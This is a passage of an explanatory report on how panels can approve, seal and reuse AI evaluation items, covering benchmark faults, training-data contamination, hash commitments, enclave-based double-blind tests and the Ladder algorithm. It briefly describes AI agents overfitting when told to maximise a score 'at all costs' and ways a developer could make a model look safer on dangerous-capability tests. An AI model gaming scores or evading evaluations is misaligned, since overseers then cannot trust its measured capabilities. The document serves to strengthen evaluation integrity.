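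Safety tests may need the most checking. Wang and colleagues' AI auditor found major faults in 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks, compared with 13.2% of mathematics tasks. About half of the faults in the safety tasks involved scoring, which often depends on AI judges and rubrics. The true rates may be lower, because the auditor raises some false alarms. On a benchmark whose maintainers had separately fixed some tasks, 58% of the auditor's findings clearly matched one of their fixes, and 71% matched at least partly. Some of its other findings were also real faults.

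Even sound items may not support the conclusions people draw from them. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A panel could ask for all of this before approving a set of items.

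### What reviewers can judge without seeing results

Reviewers can find many faults without knowing how any model performed. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspect tasks. They formed an initial judgement from the instructions, the tests and the reference solution before they could look at a model's attempts. They found 249 broken tasks, compared with 200 in a separate review that used AI agents. However, model results had helped to show where to look, because the engineers reviewed only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged using models' attempts.

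AI reviewers can also work from the task alone. Wang and colleagues compared their auditor with another tool, BenchGuard, on benchmarks with known faults. Using only the task definitions, BenchGuard clearly identified 13 of 24 faults in a biology benchmark and 10 of 12 in a scientific programming benchmark, or 19 and 11 if partial matches are counted. These figures suggest that a careful review before testing would find most faults but miss a substantial number. Wang and colleagues observe that experts often take essential context for granted and leave it out of the instructions, so outsiders may have an advantage over the people who wrote the items.

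A panel should have more than one person read each item. When Bean and colleagues had two experts independently review the same 46 papers, the experts' agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts were judging whole benchmarks rather than single items, but the result suggests one expert's opinion is not enough.

Difficulty is probably harder to judge than correctness. NAEP measures it in pilots instead of relying on its reviewers' estimates. Difficulty is especially hard to judge for AI models because their weaknesses can be surprising. Vendrow and colleagues found that leading models of early 2025 still made mistakes on elementary mathematics problems. It is unclear how well experts can predict which items a new model will fail. That uncertainty matters most for dangerous-capability evaluations, where a panel has to choose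 a score that would count as alarming.

Scoring rules for open-ended answers are also difficult to settle in advance. Pencharz and colleagues found that problems with their rubrics were hard to foresee and tended to appear when newer models wrote more detailed answers.

### Trying out items without revealing the results

Items therefore need a trial run, but an AI panel cannot run one the way NAEP does. NAEP can try its questions on tens of thousands of pupils without affecting anyone else's score, because there are millions of pupils. An AI evaluation may cover only a handful of models. If the panel tries the items on those models, it will know the results before it decides which items count. It could then drop the items on which a favoured model did badly and call them faulty.

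| Who tries the items | What the panel can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| People with the relevant skills | Whether the item is clear and solvable, and how long it takes | Cost, and people do not fail in the same ways as models |
| Older models | Whether the software works and the scoring has obvious loopholes | They may miss faults that only better answers expose |
| Current models outside the comparison | How the scoring copes with up-to-date answers | Their results hint at how the tested models will do |
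| The models under test | All of the above, for exactly the right models | The panel sees the results before approving the items |

People should attempt at least some of the items, not just read them. An engineer who tried the "get_annotation" task without seeing the tests would probably have written a correct solution and been marked wrong, which would have exposed the fault. But an expert may need several hours to write a perfect answer to one of the institute's long tasks. Two experts who each spent four hours per task would need 800 hours in total for 100 tasks. Simulated test-takers are not yet a good substitute. In May 2026, a NAEP board member reported that Hawaii had been exploring AI simulations of pilot tests but the models were not ready for statewide assessments.

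Older models are much cheaper, but a panel that keeps only the items they fail can bias the comparison. Suppose an older model solves half of the candidate items. Its successor solves 90% of those items and 30% of the rest, while a rival solves 70% and 50%, so both solve 60% of all the candidates. If the panel keeps only the items that the older model failed, the successor will score 30% and the rival 50%. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, that lower score would make the successor look safer. The panel should use the trial to find faulty items rather than to select difficult ones.

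Current models outside the comparison are the closest match to the models under test. If a model is open-weight, the panel can also run it on its own computers, without sending the items to another company. But if all the best models are in the comparison, the ones left over will be weaker. The results may also reveal more than the panel should know, since when one model does well on a test, others often do too. One solution is to have a separate team run the trial and report only suspected faults and examples of the answers that exposed them, with no scores.

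A sensible compromise is to have people attempt a sample of the items, run every item on older models, and use one current model from outside the comparison to test the scoring of open-ended answers. Some faults will still appear only when the models under test take the evaluation, and the panel will have to handle those under its amendment rules.

### Bias in the choice of items

A panel can stop a developer from choosing tests after seeing the results, but it can also introduce its own bias. Its members may already know which kinds of task favour which company. Claude models have done unusually well on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini models on a test that uses images, so a panel could deliberately help Anthropic by approving more software repair tasks, or Google by approving more image tasks.

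The damage a biased panel can do depends on how well it predicts results. In the opening example, where the model wins 14 of 40 tests, a developer who chose 12 tests after seeing the results could pick only wins, while a neutral panel would average about four. A biased panel that predicts each test's outcome correctly 60% of the time, and chooses 12 from those it expects the model to win, would pick 5.4 wins on average. With 80% accuracy, it would pick 8.2. Choosing in advance therefore limits the bias, but a panel that predicts well could still skew the result considerably.

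An open call for tasks makes it harder for a small group to control what the panel sees. Cruz and Aji propose inviting anyone to submit difficult tasks, each with a scoring plan, the source of its data, an estimate of its cost and a note on how models are likely to fail. People who submit tasks would not be allowed to enter models in the same round. This widens the pool of tasks, but the organisers still choose from it, and a developer could encourage friendly researchers to submit tasks that suit its models.

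Coverage targets restrict the panel more. A panel that must set each topic's share of items before seeing any candidates can't later add extra software repair tasks just because it likes the ones submitted. The panel could go further by judging only whether each item is good enough, then drawing the final set at random within each topic. Random selection is uncommon in AI testing. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used it even in part.

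With targets, people argue about the coverage plan instead, and that plan can also be biased. But the panel can publish the plan for comment while keeping the items secret, as NAEP does. NAEP's board received nearly 40 public comments on updating its civics framework, and one member worried about political pressure on that subject. The board plans to recruit a 20-member framework panel through open nominations. Publishing the plan probably wouldn't end disputes about what an AI test should cover, but it would let people outside the panel take part.

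NAEP also looks for bias in the pilot results. Statisticians flag an item when a group of pupils does unexpectedly well or badly on it, and reviewers then look for a reason. They do not automatically remove the item, because the groups may really differ in what they know. An AI panel could run the same check on older models from several developers. If one company's models did unusually badly on an item, the panel could look for a fault, such as an output format that those models handle poorly, and keep the item if it found none.

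Publishing dissent would help outsiders judge the panel's decisions. When NAEP's board approved its new test schedule in May 2026 by 16 votes to 3, the minutes named the three opponents and recorded that two of them objected only to the optional state tests for the final year of school. The board reviews individual questions in closed session, so the public does not see disagreements about them. An AI panel could publish its votes by item number without revealing the items. The evaluator could then report scores with and without the disputed items, so readers could see whether those items changed which model came first.

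## Keeping approved items secret and provably unchanged

A developer that can read the approved items can train its model on them. The temptation would be strong, because the panel's list would contain exactly the tasks that count, and approval months ahead would leave plenty of time for training. Suppose a model can solve 60% of tasks of a certain kind. If it memorises the answers to a quarter of the items, it will score 70% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6) without becoming any more capable. Items can also enter the training data by accident, since developers gather much of that data from the web.

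### Evidence that models have seen public tests

One way to detect contamination is to compare a public benchmark with a fresh copy. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of the public GSM8K. The two sets were hard to tell apart. People asked to find the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People also solved slightly more new problems than old ones in 15 minutes (4.4 against 4.1).

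Several families of models still did worse on the new problems, by up to 8% (Cruz and Aji quote a figure of 13%). The best models of 2024 showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues thought this was most likely because these models reasoned well enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. All of these models are now outdated, but the result suggests that contamination distorts scores most on items near the limit of what a model can do, and a panel would want many of its items to be that hard.

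Stronger and more recent evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which tested four base models (models that have finished only the first stage of training) on 20 public benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after it had answered. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, answered a programming problem from the HumanEval benchmark and then wrote out the next four problems in order, with their official solutions and even a spelling mistake ("examble") from the original. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score, marking as wrong every item the model had recited.

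| Base model | Share of HumanEval recited | Average score | Average with recited items counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjusted scores are deliberately harsh. A model could have solved some of the recited items anyway, so ERNIE's real ability is probably between its original and adjusted scores. A model can also have trained on an item without reciting it, so a low recitation rate does not prove that its training data were free of test items.

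Contamination also affects commercial models. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns trying to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce anything they had memorized. All three had been trained on at least some of the tasks or solutions. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact official fix for one task after being shown a fragment of its description, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of another task's description and fix from its ID.

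Scoring rules, like questions, can leak. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but does not give the range of each voice. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when prompted to list the task's instructions, listed all four ranges that the scoring program checks. While solving tasks normally, the model stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor. An AI judge made these counts, so they may include errors. Still, a panel that hid its questions but published its scoring code would give away part of the test.

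### How much exposure raises scores

Finding that a model has seen a test does not show how much its score rose as a result. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured that increase with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task offered four values, only one of which would make the program work, and nothing in the task indicated which. For each of two models, Singh trained pairs of copies, giving one copy in each pair the answers to half of the tasks and the other copy the answers to the rest. The two copies could then be compared on the same tasks.

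The models scored about 25% without the answers, no better than chance, and between 28% and 36% with them, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. Rewording the tasks barely reduced the gain, and changing the names and structure of the data still left 2.8 to 5.6 points, so a panel cannot make a leaked item safe by paraphrasing it. The gains varied too much between models and types of task for anyone to use them to correct the scores on another benchmark.

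A developer may not need the test items to train a model on the same problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every task in MBPP, a programming benchmark, and for 76% of the tasks in another, CodeForces. Developers' usual filters look for matching text, and none of the methods the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of these examples.

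Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half it had not trained on. They estimated that such examples make up about 4 in 10,000 in real training data, and when they included the rewritten items at that rate, scores on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, although the comparison was imperfect because the model was near chance on the benchmark chosen to match MuSR.

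If a panel publishes a coverage plan in which a fifth of the items ask a model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, a developer can write thousands of similar exercises, train on them, and raise its model's score without seeing any approved items. Hiding the whole plan would prevent this, but then outsiders couldn't object to what the test covers. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the broad abilities and their weights, and keep the formats and specific kinds of task secret until testing is over.

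### Committing to items without revealing them

When the items are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the panel changed them after it saw the results. A cryptographic commitment solves this with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a fingerprint that is usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

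A panel could use a hash as follows:

1. It puts the items, the answers, the scoring code and the rule for combining scores into a single file.
2. It encrypts the file, so that only people with the key can read it.
3. It publishes the hash of the encrypted file before testing, somewhere that records the date and that the panel cannot edit.
4. The evaluator unlocks the file and runs the models.
5. After testing, the panel releases the encrypted file and the key.
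6. Anyone can compute the hash of the released file, check that it matches the published one, and use the key to read the items.

Cruz and Aji suggest publishing the hash of an encrypted archive. A careful panel would add a second hash, computed from the unencrypted file and a long random number. Some kinds of encryption let a person prepare one file that opens to different contents under two different keys, and the second hash rules this out. The random number prevents people from guessing the contents and checking their guesses against the hash. If a panel published the plain hash of a multiple-choice answer, for example, anyone could compute the hashes of A, B, C and D and see which one matched.

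A matching hash proves that the released file is the one that existed on the published date, but not that the file stayed secret or that the panel made only one. A panel member could send every question to a developer without changing the file, and the hash would still match. A dishonest panel could also publish hashes for ten different sets of items, wait for the results, and reveal only the set it liked. The panel therefore has to announce in advance which hash belongs to which evaluation, and readers should treat a refusal to release the file as a failed commitment.

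Keeping the items secret depends on ordinary precautions, such as limiting access and recording every use. Those precautions are weakest during testing, because many proprietary models run only on their owner's computers, so an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the company. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They believed that companies did not usually train on such data, but they held back a few finished problems in case the others leaked. If a later model does much better on the used problems than on the unused ones, a leak is likely. This check needs a fairly large reserve. With 100 unused items, the standard error for a model that solves 80% of them is 4 points, so a small leak would go unnoticed.

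### The LLM Olympiad proposal

The fullest published design for a sealed test is the LLM Olympiad, which Cruz and Aji proposed in March 2026. It takes its name from school contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, where students know the rules but not the problems. Organisers would publish a "syllabus" covering input and output formats, time and length limits, and the scoring method. They would hide the problems and the task types, so a team would not know whether to expect, say, reasoning puzzles or questions that require extracting facts from documents.

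Teams would freeze their models before testing began, and every model would run through the same harness. If the organisers found a scoring fault, they would have to disclose it, fix it and rerun every model. They would publish the results first, then the tasks, scoring code and harness.

Four groups would share the work so that none controlled the whole process. A steering committee would set the rules, a task committee would choose and seal the problems, a third group would run the models, and a fourth would write the report. This would make it harder for someone who wanted a particular model to win to both choose tasks that favor it and interpret the scores. It would not stop a member of the task committee from leaking the problems.

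The design gives stronger protection when a team hands over its model, because the organisers can then run it on their own machines and control everything that happens. A company that refused to do so could instead provide online access and promise not to change the model during the test. The organisers could include a few duplicate questions to catch unexpected changes, but they could not see whether the company was using another model or extra tools. Cruz and Aji would report these results separately, as less certain. The leading proprietary models, which matter most to regulators, would fall into this less certain group unless their owners agreed to hand them over.

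The LLM Olympiad is an untested proposal. Cruz and Aji cite evidence that contamination and selective reporting are real problems, but not that their contest would fix them. They recommend a pilot with 5 to 10 tasks of 100 to 500 items each. Their suggested timetable runs roughly four to five months, from the call for tasks to the release of the files. They warn that so few tasks may not represent a model's abilities well, and that experts may be reluctant to write problems for an unproven event.

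### Contests and programmes that already hide answers

Since 1994, biologists have tested methods for predicting the shapes of proteins in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). About every two years, laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose shapes they have worked out, or soon will, but have not published. The organisers release each protein's chemical sequence, and teams submit their predictions by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results without knowing which team made which prediction. Because the shapes were unpublished, nobody could plausibly argue that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had memorised the answers when it far outperformed its rivals in 2020.

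CASP can make its questions public because only the answers need protecting, an advantage most AI panels would lack. The answers come from experiments, so the organisers don't have to write them, and often nobody knows them until shortly before the contest. Forecasting questions about future events work similarly, but a panel could not test most dangerous abilities this way.

*First Proof* (Srivastava, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents ten previously unpublished questions from the mathematicians' own research, with only the answers kept secret. The mathematicians released the questions, encrypted the answers for a short time, and published the answers on 13 February 2026. Because the questions were public, anyone could try them with any model and any amount of human help. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible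 to check, and it was sometimes unclear how much of the work the AI had done alone.

For a second batch, the organisers ran the tests themselves and had human referees check the answers. Harvard CMSA, the mathematics centre that hosted the presentation of the results in June, said in *First Proof, Second Batch* that the referees' reports and the editors' reasoning would also appear online. Scientific American reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven of the ten questions basically right. The change in procedure suggests that sealing the answers is not enough when the people being tested run the test, especially if no program can score the results.

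Two other organisations keep their test data hidden and run the evaluations themselves. One is ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that scores AI systems on hidden reasoning puzzles and certifies the results. It has recruited a panel of outside academics, initially four, to audit its testing process and help write guidance on good practice. The panel's stated role does not include approving the puzzles, so it might miss a bad choice of puzzles, though it could catch unfair treatment of a model.

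NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the US government's version. Organisations can contribute data for a test, and developers can volunteer their models. NIST scores the models on data it keeps isolated and promises to publish the results. It planned to begin testing in summer 2026 with three specialised tasks, on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. It is starting with very few outside tests and models, and warns against assuming that the results apply to other tasks.

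| System | What stays hidden during the test | Who runs the models | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP | Answers | The teams | Answers and predictions |
| First Proof, first batch | Answers | Anyone | Answers |
| ARC Prize | Puzzles in the hidden set | ARC Prize | Scores and testing method, but not the hidden puzzles |
| NIST programme | Test data | NIST | Scores |

In the NIST programme, the data owner and the model owner both have to trust NIST. That may be acceptable for specialised research models, but leading AI companies rarely let outsiders hold copies of their most valuable models.

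### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

Google DeepMind and several partners have tested a way around this problem. On 27 August, the company announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model in its Gemini family, without either side seeing the other's secrets.

In one test, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit organisation, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a benchmarking group, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined, the non-profit group that supplied the software, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that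 neither evaluator could see the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

The tests took place in a secure enclave, a protected environment in which the processor encrypts everything in its memory. Even the company that owns the computer should be unable to read the contents. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the pilot, describe the procedure:

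1. One party starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
2. Both parties ask for a signed hash of the software that is running. The signature comes from a secret key built into the chip, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for it. This check is called attestation.
3. If the hash matches the software they expected, the developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its prompts.
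4. Each party reviews the other's code, which may have secret parts blacked out. The software checks that these parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both parties agree, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they have chosen.

Attestation is meant to guarantee that the enclave is running the agreed software and that nobody can replace it without detection. The software must be safe too, since an enclave would run even a program that copied every prompt to the developer. The guarantee also assumes that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not work together to break it.

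The pilot did not fully meet this standard. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because rewriting it to use only open-source components would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system and confirm that they got an identical copy. Google owned the model, provided the cloud computer and ran the service that verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google. There is no sign that Google saw the prompts, but the pilot did not make it impossible for a determined company to see them.

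Attestation also doesn't prove that the uploaded model is the one customers use. A developer could upload a weaker version to a dangerous-capability evaluation, and the enclave would run it as agreed. The evaluator would need another check, such as comparing the uploaded model's answers to ordinary questions with those of the public model.

The pilot mainly showed that the method works with a real proprietary model and real secret prompts. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used only the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of enclaves at less than 5%, and say that legal agreements and code reviews now cause most of the delay. But the pilot needed only one graphics processor, and larger models would need many working together. The technical report gives no scores for Gemini, so the pilot is not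 evidence about how safe the model is or how much contamination usually inflates its results.

Enclaves would be most useful to an approval panel when combined with a published hash of the approved items. The enclave could hash the item file as it loaded and include that hash with the results. Outsiders could then compare the two hashes to confirm that the evaluator had used the approved items, without seeing them. The parties would still have to agree beforehand to publish the scores, because the enclave sends the results only to the people they choose.

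### The cost of secrecy

Outsiders cannot check the quality of items while they are secret. OpenAI and Wang and colleagues could audit public benchmarks only because they could inspect the tasks. A secret benchmark with as many faults could mislead people for as long as it stayed secret. Discovering a fault afterwards might also be too late if a low score had already helped a dangerous model win approval for release.

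Public access doesn't guarantee that flaws are found quickly. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and published its audit of the benchmark 18 months later, in February 2026. Private checking can be thorough. The GSM1k team had a second person solve each problem without seeing the intended answer, and this stage reduced 2,108 candidate problems to 1,419. The team also published 50 examples and the results of its difficulty checks. Readers could learn a fair amount about the test from these, but they had to trust the team about the rest.

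A panel could give outsiders stronger evidence by opening a random sample of its items after testing. It would first publish a separate hash for each item, so that it could reveal one without revealing the others. It would then choose the sample by public lottery, so that it couldn't show only its best work. Suppose it opened 50 of 500 items. If 50 of the 500 were faulty, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be less than 1%. If only 10 were faulty, the chance would be about 35%, so a clean sample would rule out widespread faults but not a few bad items. The panel would also have to replace the 50 items it had opened.

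For ordinary capability tests, releasing all the items by a fixed date would be better. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95% accuracy. A promise like this limits how long a poor test can escape scrutiny and prevents the panel from extending the secrecy to avoid embarrassment over the results.

Some items on dangerous-capability evaluations should never become public, because they would help people do harm. For these, the panel would need a second group of experts who had no part in choosing the items but were allowed to see them, and who could publish criticisms without revealing the details. This would be less convincing than public scrutiny, because outsiders would have to trust two small groups. But the second group might expose the panel's mistakes before anyone relied on the scores.

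## Reusing, correcting and replacing approved items

Good items take a lot of work to write and review, so a panel will want to use each set on more than one model. But developers learn a little about the hidden answers from every score the panel releases, and they can exploit this even if nobody leaks an item.

### How scores reveal hidden answers

Suppose a contestant who knows nothing about the subject fills in 100 answer sheets at random for a test of 500 yes/no questions, submits them and sees each sheet's score. The average score is 50%, but a sheet typically lands about 1.8 percentage points above or below that by luck. A sheet that scored 52% matches the hidden answers slightly more often than not, and so does a sheet that scored 48% once the contestant reverses all its answers.

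After reversing every sheet that scored below half, the contestant has 100 sheets that are each right about 51.8% of the time. The contestant's final submission answers each question by a majority vote of these sheets. The small advantages add up to a score of about 64%, but the contestant would still get 50% on new questions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler version that discards the low-scoring sheets and would reach about 60% here.

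The contestant would gain much less by submitting the same random sheets and keeping the best one.

| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote based on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 54% |
| 100 | 56% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 87% |

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives the general rule for n items and k submissions. If no submission depends on earlier scores, the largest gap between a score and the true accuracy grows in proportion to √(log k / n). If submissions can depend on earlier scores, the gap can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 1.4 and the second by 10.

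Tests are harder to exploit through repeated submissions when their questions have more possible answers. Feldman and colleagues found that the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. They also attacked ImageNet, a test in which models sort 50,000 photographs into 1,000 categories. After 5,000 submissions, their best attack had raised the score by only about 3 points.

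Hiding the questions does not prevent such attacks. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) used "routers" in place of random answer sheets. A router is a program that sends each question to one of two language models according to a random rule. Allouah and Duchi fixed the rules before looking at the test, so a developer could do the same with items it never sees.

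### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to limit what contestants learn from their scores. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point, and then handles each submission as follows:

1. The organiser scores the submission on the hidden items without revealing the result.
2. The organiser compares the score with the best one released so far.
3. If the new score is higher by more than the step, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and releases it as the new best.
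4. Otherwise, the organiser releases the old best score again. The contestant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

With a step of one point, the released score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. This limits how many different histories a contestant could see, and therefore how many submissions those histories could lead to. The contestant in the example would get the same reply to nearly every random sheet and would have little to combine.

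Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best released score grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where n is the number of items, and that no method can beat √(log k / n). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added randomness and improved the dependence on n from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4.

These guarantees are weak for tests of ordinary size. With 500 items and 100 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees only that the error is below about 40 points (with 95% confidence and the best choice of step). With 50,000 items, the bound is about 9 points. The method does much better in practice. Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on leaderboards with 4,000 hidden answers, and found that an ordinary leaderboard greatly overstated the attacker's accuracy, while the Ladder overstated it only slightly. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photography contest, and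 the ranking hardly changed.

The Ladder has three limits that matter to a panel:

- It tracks only the best score so far. A panel that wants to publish every model's score needs something else.
- It assumes that each contestant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a company with ten accounts would force the organiser to use about ten times as many.
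- It works best when there is only one ranking. Allouah and Duchi proved that protection weakens quickly when users can weight several criteria as they like, because many more submissions can then count as the best at something.

### Kaggle contests and the rebuilt ImageNet test

Contestants overfit when they improve on a particular set of test items without improving at the task. In practice, they have overfitted much less than the theory allows.

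Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, splits the hidden answers of each contest into two parts. Contestants see their scores on one part during the contest, and the other part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two sets of scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the best submissions, any effect was usually below one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or had not divided the answers at random.

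ImageNet had no second test set, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built one for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure to collect 10,000 new photographs. They also built a smaller one for CIFAR-10, another image test. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

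Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest ones, accuracy returned almost to its old level. If a decade of overfitting had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. Instead, the best models lost less than the others, and the ranking stayed almost the same.

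*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the Kaggle findings as a deep surprise. Blum and Hardt had already suggested an explanation. They thought developers mostly act on clear improvements and ignore small ones, as if following the Ladder voluntarily. Incentives may also have helped. Kaggle contestants gained nothing by overfitting to the visible scores, because the prize depended on other answers. An AI company that advertises its score doesn't have this reason to avoid overfitting.

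### Tests on language models

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, three of them language tasks. For each model design, they tried 30 combinations of training settings and picked the best using the test itself or a separate set of data. Using the test inflated scores, but often by less than other sources of noise, and the rankings barely changed when every design was tuned this way. However, the 30 combinations were chosen at random, so the experiment provides little evidence about the more dangerous kind of reuse, in which developers choose new settings in response to earlier test scores. Its largest language model was also tiny by current standards.

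Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied repeated feedback in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They had AI agents improve machine-learning models on eight datasets, in some cases over several hundred attempts. The agents saw a score after each attempt, and these scores stayed close to those on data the agents never used. Agents that learned only whether an attempt had beaten the previous best did just as well.

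Bertran and colleagues think that the agents overfitted so little because good strategies are simple. A fresh agent could usually match the original result from a description of at most 32 tokens, which can include few details specific to the test. The datasets were also large, with at least 5,000 scoring examples in most cases, so luck had less influence than it would on a panel's few hundred items. But when the researchers gave the agents the scoring data and told them to maximise the score "at all costs", their results on that data were more than 10% better than on unused data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

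Allouah and Duchi tested a deliberate attack on copies of four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of random routers, then combined the successful ones into a final router. When feedback was limited to new records in the overall score, the final router came first on the reused items but not on fresh ones in 48.5% of trials on average. The figure rose to 95.2% when feedback gave separate scores for each task, but only for routers that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task.

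The attacks needed 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, so a panel could block them by counting submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. The evidence so far suggests that developers who deliberately exploit a panel's scores pose a greater risk than those who only use them to guide ordinary development.

### Limits on submissions and feedback

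A low limit on submissions gives the most protection for the least effort. With ten submissions on 500 yes/no items, the guessing contestant gains only about 4 points. The limit should cover a company together with its subsidiaries and partners, or the company could use them to make extra submissions, as contestants can with multiple accounts.

The panel can also release less detailed results. A formula in Bertran and colleagues' paper can be used to compare the options if the 500 items are a random sample of the relevant tasks. The score of one model, chosen by its developer without any feedback, will be within about 6 points of the model's true ability, with 95% confidence. If the developer submits ten models in turn and learns only whether each one passed, the margin is about 10 points for all ten, whatever the developer tries. If the developer sees exact scores instead, the margin is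 about 24 points. These are worst-case figures, and the real errors would probably be much smaller.

Coarse feedback conflicts with the panel's duty to publish everything. One compromise is for the panel to announce only a pass or fail while the items are in use, give regulators the exact scores in confidence, and publish those scores when it retires the items. If buyers need exact scores straight away, the panel should replace the items sooner. It should also avoid publishing a separate score for every topic when an overall result would be enough.

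Even a pass-or-fail result on a dangerous-capability evaluation can help a developer that keeps adjusting its model until the score drops below the threshold for concern. The panel should therefore publish the number of attempts and every result, and require the developer to explain what it changed between attempts.

Keeping two hidden sets gives stronger protection. In its 2025 contest, ARC Prize ranked contestants on one set while the contest was running and chose the winners on another. Contestants had to share their solutions before they saw their final scores. A panel could similarly let developers practise on one set and save the approved items for a single run, but someone would have to write and review twice as many items.

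### Replacing items without changing the difficulty

A panel can replace some of its items on a fixed schedule, which limits both leaks and overfitting. But replacement makes scores harder to compare over time. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test, they took care to match the original, yet the new version was more difficult. By their formula, a model that scored 80% on the old photographs would score about 69% on the new ones, and a better model that scored 85% on the old ones would get about 74%. Someone who compared the second model's new score with the first model's old one would think that AI had got worse.

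On a dangerous-capability evaluation, the same mistake could make a more capable model look safer. To prevent this, the evaluator should run several older models on both the old and the new items and publish both sets of scores. The score that triggers an alarm may also need to change. The panel should settle any change before it sees how the next model performs.

The panel also needs rules for when to retire a set of tasks. These could include a certain number of submissions, evidence of a leak, or leading models' scores becoming too close to tell apart. If the panel wrote these rules down in advance, a developer could not argue for dropping a test just because its latest model had done badly.

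### Correcting a faulty item after testing begins

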